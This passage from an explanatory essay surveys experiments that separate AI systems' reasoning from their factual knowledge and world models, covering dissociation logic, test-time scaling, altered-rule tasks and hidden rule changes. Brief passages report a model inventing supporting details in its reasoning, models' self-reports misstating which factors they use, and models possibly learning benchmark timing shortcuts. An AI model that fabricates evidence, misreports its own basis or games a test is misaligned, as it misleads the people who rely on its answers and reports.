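Stanovich's two causes have rough counterparts in language models. A fact missing from a model's training data resembles a gap in a person's knowledge, and a model that answers correctly when asked neutrally but not under pressure has failed to use knowledge it has. The studies of Othello and taxi networks also found that information inside a network doesn't always govern its output properly. Ståhl and van Prooijen's motivation to be rational resembles the scoring rule, because both affect whether ability is used to be right. But caring about evidence is a fairly lasting trait in a person, while a developer can retrain a model to guess more or less readily.

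The comparison between people and models is weaker for beliefs themselves. A person who believes in astrology will usually say so again if asked tomorrow. Kalai and co-authors asked a language model for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different wrong dates. The model held no stable false belief about the date, and its answers suggest that it did not represent the date at all.

The correlations also come from different populations. A psychologist can test hundreds of people who grew up separately, whereas language models come from a few companies and learn from overlapping text. More training text gives a model both more facts and more practice at solving problems, so its knowledge and problem-solving ability can rise together even if neither causes the other. Education may have a similar effect in people, but researchers can measure a person's schooling more easily than outsiders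 can find out what a model was trained on.

Factual question sets are also poor tests of whether a model is up to date. By design, SimpleQA uses questions whose answers don't change, so a model that stopped learning in January would get the same score in December, even if the world had changed a lot in between.

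## Which experiments would tell the two abilities apart?

An experiment that changes one thing and measures whether problem-solving or accuracy suffers can show whether either ability needs the other, which a correlation between them can't. Neuropsychologists have long drawn such conclusions from patients with brain damage, and their critics have worked out where the reasoning goes wrong.

### What a dissociation can prove

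*Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* recounts that damage to Broca's area in the brain impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs comprehension. A patient who understands speech but can hardly produce it shows a single dissociation. One objection to inferring separate abilities from this is that speaking may be harder than understanding. Another is that both tasks may use different amounts of the same resource. Suppose understanding a sentence takes 3 units of this resource and producing one takes 6. If damage cuts the supply from 10 units to 5, speech fails and comprehension survives.

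A double dissociation, a term from the 1950s, adds a patient with the opposite pattern. No cut in a single supply could ruin the task that needs 3 units and spare the one that needs 6. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* sets out the general proof. Let the scores on two tasks be

$$C = f(p), \qquad D = g(p)$$

where neither score ever falls as the single process $p$ increases. If $C$ is higher in condition 2 than in condition 1, then $p$ must have increased. If $D$ is lower, $p$ must have decreased. It can't have done both, so $p$ alone can't explain the scores.

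The proof compares scores on the same task across conditions. Suppose one patient scores 60 for speech and 80 for comprehension, and another scores 50 and 40. The first does better at comprehension and the second at speech, but the second scores lower on both tasks, so having less of a single resource could still explain the difference. A related method, state-trace analysis, plots one score against the other for every condition. *In Search of the Factors Behind Naive Sentence Judgments* explains that if both scores depend on a single resource, all the points must lie on one line.

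Critics argue that a double dissociation does not show that two abilities depend on separate parts of the brain. *Systemic neuropsychology* points out that networks without separable parts can produce double dissociations too. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* describes a memory model that reproduced one without separate verbal and spatial modules. A double dissociation in an AI system would therefore show that problem-solving and accuracy can vary independently, but not that the system has a separate component for each.

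### More thinking with the same information

Experimenters can look for a dissociation by fixing what a system knows and varying how much it computes. They can set the search depth of a planning program, or block a language model's access to the web and vary how much it reasons before answering. If computation brings accuracy, longer reasoning should reduce factual errors. If accuracy depends on information, longer reasoning should help with puzzles but not with facts the model never learned. The puzzles are a control, because without them a lack of improvement on facts might only mean that the extra reasoning was ineffective.

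*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions. For most models, longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy. The model o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, with almost no change in accuracy. GPT-5 mini gave wrong answers to over 15% more of the SimpleQA questions when its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. Longer reasoning often led models to attempt more questions. For the open model gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, it went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing supporting details in its reasoning.

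Zhao and colleagues explain the flat accuracy with information theory. Let $A$ be the true answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, $M$ the trained model and $Y$ its answer after any amount of thinking. The answer can't contain more information about the fact than the model does:

$$I(A; Y) \le I(A; M)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Thinking can still bring a model closer to this limit. Gemini 2.5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose by over 6% when its thinking budget grew from 256 tokens to 1,024, then stopped rising. On questions that require combining several facts, GPT-5 gained 3 to 5% between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort. Developers have since replaced these models, but the inequality applies to their successors too.

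The way researchers vary thinking time can change the result. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used two methods. In one, the researchers asked the model for a certain amount of reasoning. In the other, they let the model decide how much to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini improved when asked to think more, but when they were left to decide, their longer answers were less accurate. A model may write a long answer because it is already failing to solve the puzzle, so researchers can better test the effect of computation by setting the amount of thinking themselves.

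Extra computation can also make a model's representation of a simple situation less accurate. Gema and colleagues told models that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer.

### Familiar worlds with altered rules

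A complementary experiment keeps the amount of computation fixed and changes the rules. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* with 11 tasks and four language models, including GPT-4. One task was addition in base 9, where each column carries at nine, so 27 + 35 is 63 instead of 62. Other tasks used a chess opening with the knights and bishops swapped, or a version of the programming language Python that counts list items from one instead of zero. A system with a general procedure should do about as well under either rule, while one that relies on familiar cases should do worse under the altered one.

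The models did substantially worse under the altered rules, though usually better than chance. In arithmetic, some fell from near-perfect to near-zero accuracy. As a control, Wu and colleagues asked each model a much simpler question about the new rule, such as which number follows a given one in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks, so misunderstanding the instructions can't explain most of its errors.

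Difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation. Base 11 has an extra digit, and a musician may transpose a melody by first recalling it in the usual key, which adds a step. But all the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10, so familiarity seems to have mattered more than the size of the change. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the altered ones, so the results aren't a double dissociation.

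More recent models show similar problems. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems stated rules that contradicted ordinary facts. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that even o3, which reasons at length, can fall back on the familiar solution to a puzzle whose conditions have changed.

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, removed the trick from 30 well-known riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so the answer involves no trick. Nine language models got 84.9% of the original riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A hundred people got 50.5% of the original riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones.

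This result does meet the strict condition for a double dissociation. The models beat the people on one task and lost to them on the other, so the scores can't be explained by a single ability that helps with both. The second factor may well be memory. Given the first 40% of each riddle, models completed up to 43% of them almost word for word. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. None of the models used extended reasoning, so the study doesn't show whether more computation would have corrected the mistakes.

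In all these experiments, the question contains the new conditions. When a change is hidden, the agent must also notice that its model is out of date. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns against treating success with announced changes as evidence that an agent can detect hidden ones.

Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaExploreBench*, tested how well eight language models adapt to hidden changes. In each episode, a model repeatedly chose one of four actions in a setting such as a factory or a hospital. It saw eight pieces of information about each case and could run experiments to find out which three affected the best action. About halfway through, the rule for the best action changed without warning. One relevant factor stopped mattering, a previously irrelevant one began to matter, and the effect of a third reversed. On a scale where random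 choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, averaged 67.

Six of the models had learned enough before the rule changed for their scores to drop measurably. Their scores fell by an average of 27 points immediately afterward, and at the end of the episode they were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. As a control, Wang and colleagues ran episodes in which the rule stayed the same. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored about 15 points higher in these, but GPT-6 Sol's score barely changed, at 62.5 compared with 61.9.

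Making the models run more experiments didn't help on average. In one episode, GPT-6 Sol varied a single factor while holding the others fixed. This should have revealed that the factor's effect had reversed, but the model kept its old belief about the direction. A shortage of evidence can't fully explain that mistake. More reasoning about the same evidence might have helped, but Wang and colleagues didn't vary how long each model reasoned.

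### Swapped and damaged sensors

An experimenter can also keep the world the same and change how information about it reaches the agent. Suppose an engineer swaps the cables of the warehouse robot's left and right cameras. The robot still receives all the information it had before, so it can in principle recover completely. If the engineer instead covers half of each lens, the robot loses some information. More computing may help it fill in the gaps from memory, but can't help it see a new obstacle that falls only in the covered area.

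The measure of interest is recovery after a fixed number of observations. If $S_0$ is the score just after the swap, $S_k$ the score after $k$ observations, and $S^*$ the score of an identical robot that learned with swapped cameras from the start, then

$$R_k = \frac{S_k - S_0}{S^* - S_0}$$

is the share of the loss that the robot has made up. A robot that falls from 90 to 30 and climbs back to 60 has recovered half, if $S^*$ is 90. If computation limits recovery, a faster processor should raise $R_k$ with the same $k$. If information is the limit, only more observations will. The robot trained with swapped cameras is a control for the possibility that the new arrangement is harder to use.

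The experiment with desert ants on stilts has the same structure, with the ants that also walked out to the food on stilts as the control. People who wear prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, at first miss what they reach for and then adapt. When they take the glasses off, they miss in the opposite direction. This after-effect shows that they changed how they link vision to movement rather than just learning to aim to one side deliberately, so it would be worth looking for in a robot.

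In the closest test among Wu and colleagues' tasks, models had to place objects on a map with the compass directions rearranged. Swapping north and south usually hurt performance least, possibly because some programming libraries draw the vertical axis upside down. But the prompt gave the new directions, so the task measured how well models followed a mapping, not how quickly they discovered one.

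### A new goal after learning

A policy can work well without containing a model that the agent can use for anything else. An experimenter can detect such a policy by changing the goal after the agent has learned the old one. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test based on this idea, in which an agent learns to move around a space with two end points. The first is worth 4 points and the second is worth 2, so from most places the agent should head for the first.

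The experimenter then lowers the first reward to 1 and lets the agent practise only in a small area around that end point, which it can't leave without ending the attempt. An agent that uses a model of the whole space should now head for the second end point from anywhere outside that area, even though it hasn't been outside since the change. An agent with only a fixed policy should keep going to the first.

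*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared three simple programs that each learned a model of a grid. They performed about equally before the task changed, but only one adapted afterward. That program updated its estimates for places all over the grid. Of the other two, one updated its estimate only for the place where it was, and the other had a model that predicted two steps ahead on the assumption that the program would behave as it had before. A fourth program, with no model, kept going to the first end point and earned more than the two that failed to adapt, which mostly moved back and forth.

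Wan and colleagues drew no conclusion about agents that had never mastered the original task. A later phase, in which the agent practised everywhere, could also show whether it could learn the new goal at all. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two larger systems that learn models from images, adapted poorly in a similar test with a simulated arm, and earlier work had found the same for MuZero. An agent that has learned a model may therefore still be unable to use it for a new goal.

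*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions with random rewards and changing dynamics. *GLOVE* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents in a frozen-lake game. The map stays the same, but the goal that was best becomes a poor one, and the agent can detect the change only from the rewards.

### An invented experiment with two agents

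The following example, with invented agents and numbers, combines several of these tests. Agents A and B first solve puzzles that state every rule. They then enter a world with a hidden rule and learn it by trial and error. Halfway through, the rule changes without warning in half of the episodes. Both agents take the whole test twice, first with 1,000 reasoning tokens per decision and then with 8,000, and get the same number of observations each time. B also takes it a third time, with 1,000 tokens and extra observations in the second half. Each percentage comes from 400 scored decisions.

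| Agent and condition | Described puzzles | Before the halfway point | End, rule unchanged | End, rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, low computation | 80% | 78% | 79% | 75% |
| A, high computation | 90% | 86% | 87% | 83% |
| B, low computation | 80% | 78% | 79% | 45% |
| B, high computation | 90% | 86% | 87% | 46% |
| B, low computation, extra observations | 80% | 78% | 80% | 74% |

The two agents' scores look identical in the first three columns, so they solve described puzzles and learn a first rule equally well. B has difficulty only when the rule changes. The test with an unchanged rule rules out fatigue or a long record of past moves as the cause. A's drop of 4 points is small enough to be chance.

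Extra computation improves B's puzzle score by 10 points but its score after the change by only 1. On its own, this single dissociation could arise just because the changed world is harder. The last row rules out that explanation. B with extra observations does worse on the puzzles than B at high computation (80% against 90%) but much better after the change (74% against 46%). By the proof above, no single process that raises both scores could produce this pattern.

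Other results for B after the change would lead to different conclusions.

| Low computation | High computation | Extra observations | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 46% | 74% | B lacks evidence, and computation can't replace it: a dissociation |
| 45% | 82% | 47% | B has the evidence but needs more computation to use it: no dissociation |
| 45% | 80% | 78% | Either one can make up for a lack of the other: no clean dissociation |
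| 45% | 46% | 47% | B may not notice the change or may cling to the old rule: a single dissociation only |

In the last case, the experimenter could tell B that the rule had changed. If its score then rose, B had failed to notice the change. If it didn't, B had failed either to work out the new rule or to act on it.

### Should researchers test behaviour or look inside?

Behaviour alone can't always separate those last two failures, and a model recovered from an agent's policy may not be one the agent uses. Two agents can make the same choices for different reasons until someone finds a situation in which those reasons lead to different choices. The inductive bias probe creates such situations, but only for a world model the experimenter has specified.

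Examining a network's internal state can reveal a world model that isn't evident from its behaviour, as it did for the taxi network, which represented the streets correctly but lost track of its position. But a probe may find information that the network never uses, and it may miss a representation in a form nobody thought to look for. Editing the internal state, as in the Othello experiments, gives stronger evidence, though outsiders usually can't do this with commercial models.

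For B, probing and editing would work best together. If a probe showed that B still represented the old rule, its model would be out of date. If the probe found the new rule but B kept acting on the old one, the fault would be in how B used its knowledge. An edit that replaced the old rule with the new one could then test whether B's choices depended on that representation.

Asking the agent is easier but less reliable, because its report can be wrong about what it uses. Wang and colleagues asked models to name the relevant factors before and after the change, and the two reports were identical in 36% of the episodes that could be compared. The models' poor scores after the change are consistent with these reports.

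### Other explanations for a difference

If a model has seen a test during training, its score may reflect memory. The riddles show that memory can raise the score on a familiar task and lower it on an altered version of it, which makes the gap look like a failure of reasoning. New tasks help only if they are as hard as the familiar ones. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier studies for comparing real and fictitious material using different questions for each. *MemoReason* itself keeps the task the same and changes only how familiar the people and things in it are.

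The wording of a prompt can also change results substantially. When Zhao and colleagues told models to answer only if they were sure, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so the researchers dropped the instruction for those two. In Wu and colleagues' study, asking PaLM-2 to think step by step made it much worse at ordinary addition. A result is more convincing if it holds across several wordings.

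A harness can supply the ability being tested. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a machine that lit up when certain objects were on it, and changed the rule partway through. In one version, a second model checked for signs that a working rule had failed. If it found them, the harness added an instruction that began, "The causal rule appears to have changed." Any success at noticing the change therefore belongs to the whole system, not to Sonnet alone. *EvoBelief* (2026) describes another such system, which discards a rule about which key opens a door once the results contradict it.

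A harness can also remove information from the model's context, as AdaExploreBench does by default with past cases and choices. Leaving them in raised the average score by about 9 points, so some of the apparent failure to learn came from missing records, much as it did for GPT-6 Astra in the Standard harness of ARC-AGI-3.

Scores near the top or bottom of a scale hide differences. If A and B both solved 99% of the described puzzles, one could still be far better at harder ones, so their equal scores would be a poor control. At the low end, Llama 3.1 8B lost little performance when the rule changed in AdaExploreBench because it had learned almost nothing beforehand.

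Finally, a model may recognise the test. AutumnBench tells players that a rule will change, so it can't show whether they would have suspected a change unprompted. In AdaExploreBench, the change always comes after the fifth, sixth or seventh of twelve rounds. A model trained on the benchmark's 1,000 training episodes might learn when to look without getting better at noticing changes elsewhere. Experimenters can make this shortcut harder to learn by varying the timing and mixing in episodes without a change. They also have to count false alarms in those episodes, because an agent that always reports a change will never miss a real one.
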